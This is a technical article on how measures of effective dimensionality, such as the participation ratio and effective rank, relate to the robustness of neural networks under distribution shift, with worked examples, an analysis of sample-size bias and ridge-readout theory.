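# Effective dimensionality and the variance spectrum of neural representations as predictors of robustness to distribution shift

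## What a representation's spectrum is and what robustness means

An artificial neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into a long list of numbers before it produces an answer. Across many inputs, these lists vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. Effective dimensionality is a single number that measures how widely this variation spreads over the available directions. Several research groups have proposed it, or closely related measures, as an early sign of robustness, meaning how well a network will perform on data unlike its training data. If they are right, researchers could predict whether a network will fail on new data without needing that data to compute the measure.

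In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) look for measurements on familiar data that predict failure on unfamiliar data, without knowing what the unfamiliar data will be. They compare this to how doctors used cholesterol to anticipate heart disease before anyone had worked out the biochemistry. *TopoGeoScore* (2026) proposes a score for the geometry of representations and addresses an everyday version of the problem, in which an engineer must choose which of several saved copies of a network to deploy when all are about equally accurate on familiar data.

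### Representation, covariance and spectrum

A representation is the list of numbers, called activations, that a network computes for an input at a given layer. Studies of image classifiers usually use the penultimate layer, the last one before the output, because only a linear map is needed to get from its activations to the prediction. That map, the readout, computes a weighted sum of the activations for each class, and the class with the largest sum is the prediction. ResNet-50, a standard image network, has 2,048 activations in this layer.

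Write zᵢ for the representation of the i-th of n inputs and z̄ for the average representation. The covariance matrix is

C = (1/n) Σᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)(zᵢ − z̄)ᵀ

The diagonal entries of the representations' covariance matrix C are the variances of individual activations, and the other entries are the covariances between pairs of activations. For any direction u of length one, uᵀCu is the variance of the representations along u. The direction with the largest variance is the first eigenvector of C, and that variance is the first eigenvalue, λ₁. Each later eigenvalue is the largest variance along any direction orthogonal to all the earlier eigenvectors. The spectrum is the list of eigenvalues in descending order, and their sum is the total variance. A measure of effective dimensionality summarizes the spectrum in one number, which is low if the first few eigenvalues account for nearly all the variance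 and high if many eigenvalues are of similar size.

Suppose a network sorts photographs of animals, and its representations vary in only three ways: with the animal's shape, with the background (from green to sandy) and with the picture's brightness. If these vary independently, with variances 6, 3 and 1, the spectrum is 6, 3, 1. A second network with variance 1 for shape, 3 for background and 6 for brightness has the same spectrum, because the eigenvalues give the size of each variance but not its source. Every measure of effective dimensionality therefore gives the two networks the same value, although most of the variance comes from shape in the first and from brightness in the second.

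In real photographs, cows tend to stand on grass and camels on sand. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) reduces this situation to two numbers, each +1 or −1, with a correlation α between them. If the first number represents the animal's shape and the second its background, the covariance matrix has ones on the diagonal and α off it, so its eigenvalues are 1 + α and 1 − α. At α = 0.9 they are 1.9 and 0.1. The direction with the larger variance runs from "cow on grass" to "camel on sand", and the other captures exceptions such as a cow on a beach. A principal direction can therefore mix shape and background, and the correlation between them is enough to make the spectrum steeper.

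### Core, nuisance and spurious directions

Whether a direction helps on new data depends on its relation to the label. A core direction, such as the animal's shape, keeps its relation to the label under the shift. A nuisance direction, such as brightness, carries variation that is irrelevant to the label. A spurious direction, such as background, is a nuisance direction that correlates with the label in training but not reliably after the shift.

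*Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto et al., 2025) states the distinction formally. It splits an input into a core part, whose distribution given the label is the same in training and test data, and a spurious part, whose distribution given the label differs. Whether a part is spurious therefore depends on the training and test data. If the new photographs also show cows on grass, relying on the grass doesn't reduce accuracy.

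*Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) gives an alternative definition, based on an imagined ideal dataset with every animal on every background. Robust features are the least information that suffices to predict the label in that dataset, and a representation contains spurious features if knowing the robust features still leaves part of it uncertain. For example, knowing that a picture contains a horse doesn't tell you whether the horse is on a race track or a beach, so a representation that encodes the background contains spurious features. This definition is broader than the one used here, because it would also count brightness as spurious.

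One can also test directly whether a trained model relies on the background. Bombari and Mondelli take a picture of a boat on blue water, replace the boat with an unrelated object such as a truck, and keep the water. They then measure the covariance between the model's output and the original label, "boat". This covariance is zero for a model that ignores the background.

These definitions all concern features of the input, so applying them to directions inside a network is a simplification. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) justifies this by arguing that a few components of a learned representation usually suffice for the task, so one can treat the rest as nuisance. That seems reasonable as a model, but the core and nuisance directions need not be the principal directions, as the example of the cow on the beach illustrates.

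### Kinds of distribution shift

Data from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID), and data from any other distribution are out-of-distribution (OOD). OOD covers at least five experimental situations, which place quite different demands on a representation.

In the first, the classes are new. Chou and colleagues train networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and test them on datasets with other classes, such as CIFAR-100. The original readout has no outputs for the new classes, so researchers freeze the network and train a new readout, called a linear probe, on labelled examples from those classes. The probe's accuracy measures how well the frozen representation separates classes that the network was never trained to separate.

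When the correlation between background and label changes, the classes and the readout stay the same. The usual test for this shift is Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds in which the background mostly matches the bird. Researchers score it by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background the model handles worst. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, reports 57.3% for ordinary training and 85.8% for training rebalanced using labels for each combination, so the core feature, the bird itself, could evidently be learned from the data.

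Corruptions lower an image's quality but keep its content. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) includes 38 of them in its tests, such as noise, blur, artificial fog and heavy compression. Adversarial perturbations are much smaller but much more harmful, because they are computed for a particular model, using its gradients to find the most damaging change within a fixed limit. In one of the paper's settings, each pixel value can change by at most 2/255 of its range.

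The last kind of shift is a new domain, such as another hospital's scanner, another camera or another sort of text, where many things can change at once. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) trains 108 small language models on the Pile, a large and mostly English text collection, and tests them on program code. The Pile includes some code, so the shift is milder than it sounds. The models are scored by loss, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the text that actually comes next.

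Robustness to one of these often does not carry over to the others. Taori and colleagues tested 204 image models under 213 conditions and found that models robust to artificial changes, such as added noise, were often little or no more robust to natural ones, such as a newly collected set of photographs. A spectrum that predicts a network's robustness to noise may therefore not predict its robustness to a change of camera.

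### Three outcomes

Even for a fixed shift, "more robust" can mean having higher accuracy on the shifted data or losing less accuracy under the shift. In an example from Taori and colleagues, model A has an accuracy of 0.80 on the standard test set and 0.75 on the shifted one, while model B has 0.90 and 0.76. B is slightly better by OOD accuracy, but A is far better by the accuracy gap (ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy), because it loses 5 points and B loses 14.

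Their own preference is for a third outcome, OOD accuracy beyond what ID accuracy predicts, which they call effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f))

Here β is a baseline that they get by plotting the OOD accuracy of many ordinary models against their ID accuracy, on a rescaled axis, and fitting a straight line. Suppose the line predicts an OOD accuracy of 0.66 for A, whose ID accuracy is 0.80, and 0.78 for B, whose ID accuracy is 0.90. Then A scores +0.09 and B scores −0.02. A model exactly on the line scores zero, even if its OOD accuracy is far below its ID accuracy.

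A high score on this measure does not guarantee a useful model, as *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) also points out. Taori and colleagues took networks trained to resist adversarial perturbations and tested them on neighbouring frames of video. These networks averaged 6.7 points above the baseline, but the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames than the same network without that training. The baseline also depends on the choice of in-distribution test set. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) compares models trained on ImageNet, the standard large set of labelled photographs, with models trained on YFCC, a collection from Flickr. For such a mixture of models, there is no single obvious in-distribution accuracy to put on the horizontal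 axis.

The three outcomes do not suit every shift equally. The gap means little when the shift introduces new classes. If a network scores 95% on ten classes and a probe scores 60% on a hundred other classes, the 35-point gap reflects the different difficulty of the two tasks at least as much as any loss of robustness. For language models, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) uses a measure related to effective robustness. It regresses in-domain performance out of the results on each OOD test set before correlating the residuals.

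### Why ID accuracy is the baseline

The adjustment matters because ID accuracy is a very good predictor of OOD accuracy. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained and tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks. For 1,060 models trained on CIFAR-10, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, ID accuracy explained 99.5% of the variance in accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a later re-creation of the test set. For 219 ImageNet models tested on the re-created test set ImageNet-V2, it explained 99.6%. Changing the model's size, the length of training or the amount of data moved models along the line relating ID to OOD accuracy, and rarely off it. *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) likewise found ID classification error to be the strongest ID predictor of OOD error. In Kulkarni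 and colleagues' language models, the loss on code closely followed the loss on familiar text.

Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, reports a correlation of 0.75 between the effective dimension of a network's output representation and its accuracy, with the network's capacity held fixed. Where OOD accuracy follows ID accuracy as closely as Miller and colleagues found, any spectral measure that correlates with ID accuracy would also correlate with OOD accuracy, even if it had nothing to do with robustness. To be informative about robustness, the measure has to predict OOD accuracy better than ID accuracy does, or distinguish between models with the same ID accuracy.

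Choosing among checkpoints requires similar care. In one CIFAR experiment, *Representation Geometry as a Diagnostic for Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2026) selected the checkpoint with the best OOD accuracy, 89.75%, using a geometric quantity called torsion. That checkpoint came from epoch 199, which appears to be the end of the run. If so, keeping the final checkpoint would have done as well.

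ID accuracy sometimes fails to predict OOD accuracy. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy at detecting tumours in tissue slides ranged from about 50% accuracy, which is chance level, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. Sanyal and colleagues made OOD accuracy fall as ID accuracy rose on satellite images by combining a spurious link between region and label with wrong labels that the networks had memorised.

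A strong positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy over a whole test set can also hide a negative correlation within a large part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found a correlation of 0.86 over a full set of chest X-rays from a new source, but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, more than three quarters of the total. Their method searches for images that make the correlation as low as possible, so a negative sign alone would be weak evidence, but they evaluated the correlation on models not used in the search. Selecting the most often misclassified images did not produce the same reversal. In photographs from camera traps, the subset their method selected contained half-hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the remaining images resembled the training data, with bobcats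 centred and in daylight.

ID accuracy thus predicts OOD performance least reliably when spurious correlations change. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* audits the leading OOD datasets and concludes that most contain no harmful change of this kind, so many standard tests miss this case. A spectral measure would have the most room to improve on ID accuracy when these correlations change, but prediction would also be hardest there. The existing methods for predicting OOD performance that *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares break down on datasets with strong spurious correlations.

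### Two opposed intuitions

One argument for a broad spectrum is that it preserves features a new task may need. A network can tell cows from camels without representing the shape of their ears, so training can remove the variance along that direction without lowering ID accuracy. A probe later trained to separate sheep from goats then cannot use ear shape. On this view, low effective dimensionality is a sign of overspecialisation.

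The contrary argument is that extra directions let in noise and spurious cues, so a good representation discards them. Suppose a few of the animal photographs used for training carry the wrong label. To fit them, the network has to use incidental features of each picture, such as its brightness or a fence post in the corner, and more of these features are available when the network represents more directions. The readout may give each feature only a small weight, but when the data shift, many small errors that push the output the same way can add up to more than the core signal. This is roughly the mechanism in Sanyal and colleagues' analysis.

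Chou and colleagues note that networks which generalise well ID often have low-dimensional final-layer representations, while other experiments improved OOD performance by making features more diverse. Kulkarni and colleagues call the evidence on language models "fragmented and at times contradictory". Yadav found support for both views in the same networks. Accuracy was higher where the output representation had more effective dimensions, which Yadav interprets as richness, and also where the number of dimensions fell more steeply between input and output, which Yadav interprets as refinement.

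## How the spread of variance is measured

Some of this disagreement may come from the measures. Researchers use "effective dimensionality" for at least six formulas, and two of them can rank the same pair of networks in opposite orders. A spectrum with eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1 illustrates how the formulas differ. Its total variance is 8, so the four directions have shares of the variance pᵢ = λᵢ/Σλ of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125.

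### Six measures

The participation ratio is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

In the example, the participation ratio is 64/22, or 2.91. If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it is exactly D, the same as the rank. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) explain in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that people prefer the participation ratio to the rank because one extra, tiny eigenvalue raises the rank by one but hardly changes the participation ratio.

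The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the shares:

erank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Roy and Vetterli's *The Effective Rank* (2007) proposed the effective rank for signal processing, where engineers often adjust parameters to reduce the rank of a matrix. Gradient methods cannot minimise the rank because it takes only whole-number values. The effective rank varies continuously between 1 and the rank.

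The example has an effective rank of 3.36 or 3.83, depending on which matrix is used, because Roy and Vetterli define the measure on the singular values of a matrix without specifying which one. The singular values of the covariance matrix are its eigenvalues, and they give 3.36. The singular values of the centred data matrix, which has one row per input, are proportional to the square roots of those eigenvalues (2, 1.41, 1 and 1), and they give 3.83. Taking square roots brings large and small values proportionally closer together, so the effective rank of the data matrix is always at least as high as that of the covariance matrix.

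The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared entries (its squared Frobenius norm) divided by the square of its largest singular value. For the centred data matrix, this equals the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue, Σλᵢ/λ₁, which is 8/4 = 2. Applying the same definition to the covariance matrix gives 22/16, or 1.375.

The numerical rank is the number of eigenvalues above a threshold. Chou and colleagues count those that are at least a thousandth of the largest, so the example has a numerical rank of 4. Applying a threshold of a thousandth to the singular values of the data matrix instead would lower the cutoff to a millionth of the largest variance.

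Another common count is the number of components needed to reach 90% of the variance, adding the eigenvalues from largest to smallest. In the example, the running total goes from 50% to 75%, 87.5% and 100%, so the count is 4, but a threshold of 85% would make it 3. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, describes such thresholds as often arbitrary. The choice of threshold makes a large difference on real data. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, converted metaphors written by 15 language models into vectors, with 750 metaphors for each of twelve topics. Depending on the topic and the embedding model, reaching 90% of the variance took 60 to 110 components, and reaching 95% took 113 to 189.

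The decay exponent α describes how fast the eigenvalues fall. If the n-th eigenvalue λₙ is proportional to n^(−α), then a plot of ln λₙ against ln n is a straight line with slope −α. *α-ReQ* (Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues, 2022) estimated α by fitting such a line to the spectra of image networks. The work partly followed up recordings from the visual cortex of mice and monkeys, where α is close to 1, a value with a special role in theories of how smooth a representation is.

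Fitting a line to the example gives α = 1.08, but the result depends on the range of eigenvalues fitted. The first two alone give 1.00, and the first three give 1.23. The range matters even more in a long spectrum, because an unweighted fit reflects the tail much more than the few directions with most of the variance. In a spectrum of 2,000 eigenvalues, half the points lie beyond the thousandth, in a narrow strip at the right of the plot.

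### Which measures react to the tail

If we add a weak tail of 100 directions to the example, each with a variance of 0.01, the tail holds a ninth of the new total variance. The table also shows the opposite change, in which the largest eigenvalue grows from 4 to 40 and the others stay fixed.

| Measure | 4, 2, 1, 1 | With 100 eigenvalues of 0.01 added | 40, 2, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical rank (threshold 1/1,000) | 4 | 104 | 4 |
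| Components for 90% of variance | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| Effective rank, from singular values | 3.83 | 60.8 | 2.80 |
| Effective rank, from eigenvalues | 3.36 | 6.95 | 1.49 |
| Participation ratio | 2.91 | 3.68 | 1.21 |
| Total variance over largest eigenvalue | 2 | 2.25 | 1.10 |
| Decay exponent, fitted to all eigenvalues | 1.08 | 0.68 | 2.77 |

Adding the tail changes the participation ratio by less than one unit, doubles the effective rank computed from eigenvalues, and multiplies the effective rank computed from singular values by 16. The numerical rank rises from 4 to 104, but it would have stayed at 4 if each new eigenvalue had been 0.003 instead of 0.01.

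One formula accounts for much of this pattern. For a number q other than 1, define

D_q = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

D_q equals the rank at q = 0, approaches the effective rank computed from eigenvalues as q approaches 1, equals the participation ratio at q = 2, and approaches the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue as q grows without limit. In the example, these four values are 4, 3.36, 2.91 and 2. D_q never rises with q because a higher q gives more weight to the largest shares.

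Splitting the same tail variance over 10,000 directions instead of 100 leaves the participation ratio at 3.68 but raises the eigenvalue-based effective rank from 6.95 to 11.6.

The participation ratio and effective rank can therefore order two networks differently. A network with five equal eigenvalues and the rest zero scores 5 on both measures. The earlier example with a tail of 100 directions has a participation ratio of 3.68 and an effective rank of 6.95, so it has fewer dimensions than the first network by one measure and more by the other. The two measures give weak directions different weight, and the right weight depends on whether those directions hold anything useful.

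These measures differ much more in spectra of realistic length. If 2,048 eigenvalues, the width of ResNet-50's penultimate layer, fall exactly as 1/n (α = 1), the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue is 8.2 and the participation ratio is 41. The effective rank is 281 when computed from eigenvalues and about 1,590 when computed from singular values. About 900 components are needed to reach 90% of the variance. The participation ratio would be 967 with α = 0.5 and 2.5 with α = 2.

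All six measures stay the same if every eigenvalue doubles, so they describe the shape of the spread, not its size. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this difference mattered when they compared models' metaphors for twelve topics. "Time" was the least varied topic when measured by how close together each model's answers lay, since four in five answers compared time to a river. It was nevertheless one of the two most varied by effective rank and participation ratio, because the little scatter that remained was spread across many directions.

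### Other quantities with similar names

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the set, which may be curved. It can be smaller or larger than the effective dimensionality. Points on a circle have an intrinsic dimension of 1, because an angle locates each of them, but a participation ratio of 2. A curve that bends through a hundred directions also has an intrinsic dimension of 1. As Del Giudice illustrates with ellipsoids, stretching a solid ball into a cigar lowers its effective dimensionality towards 1 but leaves its intrinsic dimension at 3.

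This distinction removes part of the apparent conflict in the literature. Chou and colleagues note that networks which generalise well often have low-dimensional final layers, but they cite a finding about intrinsic dimension, which does not conflict with a result in favour of a high participation ratio.

TwoNN, a popular estimator of intrinsic dimension, uses the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours. Chun and colleagues tested it on simulated data with a known dimension and found that moderate noise made its estimates much too high, because noise spreads neighbouring points in every direction. Their own estimator computes a corrected participation ratio within small balls around each point, and it recovered the true dimension as the balls shrank.

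A different formula appears in statistics and in Bayesian work on neural networks:

N_eff(A, z) = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + z)

Here A is a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues λᵢ, and z is a positive constant. This is called the ridge form after ridge regression, where z is the strength of the penalty on large weights. A direction counts as nearly 1 if its eigenvalue is far above z and as nearly 0 if it is far below. The eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1 give 2.47 at z = 1 and 3.75 at z = 0.1. Unlike the six measures above, the ridge form depends on the overall scale of the eigenvalues. Multiplying them all by ten has the same effect as dividing z by ten.

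*Complexity Matters* (Khachaturov and Mullins, 2024) uses the ridge form, which it calls "effective dimensionality", and reports that image classifiers with lower values tend to resist adversarial perturbations better. However, its matrix A is the Hessian of the loss, the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the network's parameters. The eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change, so the sum roughly counts the combinations of parameters that the data determine. A network could have few such combinations and still have representations with a broad variance spectrum. The result is therefore not evidence that low-dimensional representations are robust, although the headline finding suggests it.

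The spectrum of a layer's weight matrix differs from the spectrum of the representation it produces. If a layer computes z = Wh from the previous layer's activations h, the covariance of its output is C_z = W C_h Wᵀ, where C_h is the covariance of h. The representation's spectrum thus depends on the data as well as the weights, and can be inferred from the weights alone only if the incoming activations vary equally in all directions. Suppose W is the 4 × 4 identity matrix and C_h has the eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1. Then W has a stable rank of 4, because it stretches all directions equally, while the centred outputs have a stable rank of 2.

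### Pooled and per-class covariance

Researchers compute the covariance either over all inputs together or within each class separately. The pooled covariance is the sum of two parts:

C = C_within + C_between

C_within is the average covariance within the classes, and C_between is the covariance of the class means, weighted by class size. Suppose the data in the example come from two equally common classes whose means differ only along the first direction, with a between-class variance of 3. The within-class variances are then 1, 2, 1 and 1, and the per-class participation ratio is 25/7, or 3.57, compared with 2.91 for the pooled data. If the class means move apart until the between-class variance is 39, the pooled spectrum becomes 40, 2, 1, 1 and its participation ratio falls to 1.21, while the per-class value stays at 3.57. Pooled dimensionality can therefore fall simply because the classes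 are better separated.

With more classes, the pooled value can mislead in the other direction. The means of ten classes span at most nine directions. If the means are equally far apart and each class has shrunk almost to a point, the pooled participation ratio is about 9 whatever the shape of the classes. Roy and Vetterli proved more generally that the effective rank of a sum of two covariance matrices is at most the sum of their effective ranks. The pooled effective rank of a ten-class network, computed from eigenvalues, therefore exceeds the within-class effective rank by at most 9.

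Per-class measures do not depend on size, so a class that has shrunk a thousandfold in every direction has the same participation ratio as before. To capture the shrinkage, Chou and colleagues also compute a quantity known as NC1, tr(C_within C_between†)/P, which compares the spread inside the classes with the distance between them. Here P is the number of classes and † marks a pseudo-inverse, an inverse restricted to the directions in which the class means differ. In the two-class example, NC1 is 1/6 when the between-class variance is 3 and 1/78 when it is 39.

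### Dimensions that matter for separating classes

The participation ratio weights every input in a class equally, though some inputs matter far more than others for distinguishing that class from neighbouring ones. The GLUE framework (Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency), which Chou and colleagues use, weights inputs by their importance for classification. It represents each class as a class manifold, which consists of the class's representations and all the points between them.

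GLUE first measures how separable the classes are. It projects the representations onto random subspaces with fewer dimensions and checks whether a flat boundary can still separate the classes. The critical number of neurons, N_crit, is the smallest number of dimensions at which this succeeds at least half the time. Classes that lie far apart remain separable in few dimensions, so their N_crit is low.

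For two classes, the theory calculates N_crit using random vectors t drawn from a Gaussian distribution. For each t, the anchor points are the two points, one from each class manifold, that make the projection of t onto the plane through them and the origin as long as possible. N_crit is the average squared length of this projection. Points that matter for separating the classes are often chosen as anchor points, much as a support vector machine relies on the few examples nearest its boundary.

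Each anchor point then splits into a centre, which is its average over all draws of t, and a deviation from that centre. Three quantities follow for each draw:

- a is the squared length of t projected onto the span of the anchor points.
- b is the squared length of t projected onto the span of the deviations alone.
- c is a discounted version of b, which becomes smaller as the centres grow relative to the deviations.

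With E for the average over draws, the GLUE measures are

D_eff = E[b]/P,  R_eff = √(E[c]/E[b − c]),  Ψ_eff = E[c]/E[a]

The effective dimension D_eff counts the directions in which the anchor points of a class vary. The effective radius R_eff is the size of that variation relative to the centres. The utility Ψ_eff lies between 0 and 1, and it approaches 0 when classes collapse to points, which Chou and colleagues interpret as compression beyond what separation requires. Together they give

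N_crit = P · D_eff / (Ψ_eff · (1 + R_eff⁻²))

Substituting the definitions reduces the right-hand side to E[a], which is N_crit. The formula therefore divides separability exactly into three parts for any set of representations. Two classes with D_eff = 10, R_eff = 1 and Ψ_eff = 0.9 need 20/(0.9 × 2), or about 11, dimensions. Halving the radius reduces this to about 4.

A lower D_eff makes the familiar classes easier to separate, other things being equal, but Chou and colleagues found that a higher D_eff predicts better accuracy on new classes. The spectrum alone does not determine D_eff. Two networks whose classes all have the eigenvalues 4, 2, 1 and 1 can differ in D_eff, because the anchor points depend on where the other classes lie. Chou and colleagues take 50 points from each class and analyse the classes in pairs.

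### Too few samples

The covariance matrix of n centred representations has at most n − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, so the variance across 50 inputs can span at most 49 directions. The participation ratio is underestimated even when it is well below this limit, and Chun and colleagues identify a specific cause of the error.

Leaving centring aside, Σλᵢ is the average squared length of the representations, and Σλᵢ² is the average squared inner product over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. When the dimensionality is high, different inputs tend to have nearly orthogonal representations, so their inner products are small. A representation's inner product with itself is its squared length, which is large in any number of dimensions. These self-pairs have no weight in an unlimited population but make up 1/n of the pairs in a sample of n inputs, where they inflate the denominator,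 Σλᵢ², and lower the participation ratio.

Let γ be the true participation ratio. To leading order, Chun and colleagues find that the usual estimate has an extra bias of

−γ(γ − 1) · (1/(nψ) + 1/(mψ̃))

where m is the number of sampled neurons. The factor ψ equals 1 if all representations have the same length and is smaller if their lengths vary; ψ̃ is the corresponding factor for neurons. The term with m matters in brain recordings, which capture only some of the neurons. In an artificial network every activation is available, so only the number of inputs matters.

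The bias grows with the square of γ, so it is largest for high-dimensional representations. If all representations have the same length, the estimate is roughly γn/(n + γ − 1), by the argument about self-pairs. A true value of 50 is then estimated as 45.5 from 500 inputs and as 25.3 from 50. With 50 inputs, a true value of 25 is estimated as 16.9, so a twofold difference between networks appears as a 1.5-fold difference. A sample of 50 inputs is realistic, since the ImageNet validation set has 50 images per class.

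The correction averages only over distinct inputs and, where neurons are sampled too, over distinct neurons. Centring introduces products of up to four inputs, so the method needs at least four inputs. The corrected numerator and denominator are each unbiased. Their ratio is still slightly biased, but in simulations with a true dimensionality of 50 the error was very small except at tiny sample sizes.

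Chun and colleagues also applied the correction to Llama 3, a language model with 4,096 activations per layer, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With only 48 sentences per language, the uncorrected estimate was far too low in every layer, though it still showed the same overall pattern, rising towards the middle layers and then falling. Correcting for the sampled sentences alone worked as well as the full correction. An uncorrected estimate can therefore be good enough to compare the layers of one network on one set of inputs, but it is much less reliable for comparing studies with different sample sizes.

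Other measures also depend on sample size, and there is no equally simple way to correct them. Schaeffer and colleagues needed 60 to 110 components to explain 90% of the variance in their own data, but 152 or 186 in a second collection of metaphors about time. The second collection came from different models, but it was also larger, with 2,150 responses instead of 750, which may explain some of the difference.

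Noise raises effective dimensionality, as Del Giudice points out, because it weakens the correlations between variables and spreads variance into every direction. A network whose representations retain random noise from its input images can look richer for that reason alone.

### Centring, scaling and outliers

The spectrum 40, 2, 1, 1, which has a participation ratio of 1.21, can also arise from the original example without any change in what the network has learned.

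If the mean is not subtracted, the matrix measures distance from the origin instead of variance. Suppose the largest eigenvalue is 4 with centring, and the mean representation points along that eigenvalue's direction with a squared length of 36. Without centring, the largest eigenvalue is 40. In many image networks the penultimate activations are never negative, so the mean is far from zero and the effect can be large. Chun and colleagues centre each neuron over the inputs, which gives a different number from centring each input over the neurons.

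Changing the units of one activation does the same. Suppose the four directions are four uncorrelated activations. Multiplying the first by √10 and dividing its readout weights by √10 leaves the predictions unchanged but raises the first variance to 40. These measures stay the same when the whole representation is rotated or rescaled, but rescaling single activations changes them.

Standardising each activation to a variance of 1, which is equivalent to using the correlation matrix, removes this dependence on units but also changes what the counts measure. The four uncorrelated activations then all have eigenvalues of 1, and every count gives 4. An activation that barely varies, perhaps only because of noise, now counts as much as any other. Del Giudice writes that uncorrelated variables always reach the maximum with the correlation matrix, but with the covariance matrix they must also have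 equal variances.

In large language models, a few activations are often many times larger than the rest, and the participation ratio then mostly reflects those few. Computing the ratio with and without them shows how much they affect it. A few unusual inputs can have a similar effect. Chun and colleagues offer a weighted version of their estimator that gives outlying inputs less influence.

### Choice of layer

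Dimensionality varies so much with depth that the choice of layer can matter more than the choice of network. Agrawal and colleagues found that α was below 1 in most intermediate layers of convolutional networks, above 1 in most intermediate layers of vision transformers, and close to 1 in the deepest layers of both. The measured difference between the two architectures would therefore be large at mid-depth and almost zero in the deepest layers.

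"The penultimate layer" can refer to different activations. In a ResNet, Chou and colleagues use the activations after averaging over all positions in the image, which removes variation between positions. In VGG, they use the output of the last convolutional stage. For text, Chun and colleagues use the representation of the sentence's last token, which is a word or word fragment. Averaging over the whole sentence would give a different spectrum.

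The choice of inputs matters as much as the choice of layer. Agrawal and colleagues measure α on the network's activations for the new task's images, so their measure requires data from the new task, while those of Chou and colleagues do not.

### What to report

A statement such as "the effective dimensionality is 40" therefore means almost nothing by itself. To compare that number with others, readers need to know the formula, including whether it uses eigenvalues or singular values and any threshold or fitting range. They also need to know the layer, its width and any averaging over positions or tokens, as well as the dataset, the number of examples and whether the covariance is pooled or per class. They need to know, too, whether the researchers centred or rescaled the activations and whether they corrected for sample size.

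A complete report could read: "We computed a participation ratio of 40 from the eigenvalues of the pooled covariance of a ResNet-50's 2,048 average-pooled activations on 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. We centred the activations but did not rescale them, and we corrected the ratio for sample size."

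## How variance decides what a linear readout can use

The variance spectrum affects prediction only through the readout. In principle, a linear readout can use any direction in which the representation varies, because a large weight can make up for a small variance. But most methods of fitting a readout penalise large weights. Ridge regression, a standard way to fit a linear probe, minimises the squared error plus a penalty μ times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty limits how closely the readout can fit noise, but it also limits how much the readout can use low-variance directions, since they need large weights.

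### Why small variances need large weights

Santoso, Fadil and colleagues (2026) calculate this effect in *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* for an idealised case with unlimited training data. The label is ΣθᵢGᵢ plus noise, where the factors Gᵢ are independent with variance 1, and θᵢ is how strongly the label depends on factor i. Direction i of the representation is √λᵢ·Gᵢ, so it has variance λᵢ. Changing the spectrum only rescales the factors, so every spectrum preserves all the information about the label.

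Suppose the label equals a single factor. The readout needs a weight of 1/√λ to reproduce it exactly. The square of that weight is 1/λ, which is 0.56 for a variance of 1.8 and 5 for a variance of 0.2. With μ = 1, an exact fit at the lower variance would add a penalty of 5 to remove a squared error of 1, so the fitted weight is much smaller than 1/√λ.

In general, the weight wᵢ minimises (θᵢ − wᵢ√λᵢ)² + μwᵢ². Setting the derivative to zero gives

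wᵢ = θᵢ√λᵢ/(λᵢ + μ)

The readout therefore recovers a fraction λᵢ/(λᵢ + μ) of factor i's contribution and misses the remaining μ/(λᵢ + μ). Squaring what it misses and adding over the directions gives the excess risk, which is the expected squared error beyond the noise in the labels:

R = μ² Σ θᵢ²/(λᵢ + μ)²

The recovered fractions sum to N_eff, the ridge form of effective dimensionality, for the covariance matrix with z = μ. N_eff measures how many directions the readout can use. The risk also depends on whether the label varies along those directions.

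### When a higher effective rank helps

Santoso and colleagues then ask what happens when the variance spreads more evenly. They hold the total variance fixed, since scaling up the whole representation would simply weaken the penalty. Of the d directions, r have a high variance a and the rest have a low variance b. Raising b and lowering a increases the effective rank, computed from eigenvalues. Let η be the share of Σθᵢ² that lies in the high-variance block. They prove that a small increase in effective rank lowers the risk if η is below the threshold

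η* = r(a + μ)³ / [r(a + μ)³ + (d − r)(b + μ)³]

and raises it if η is above the threshold. The cubes come from differentiating 1/(λ + μ)², which falls steeply when λ is small and slowly when λ is large.

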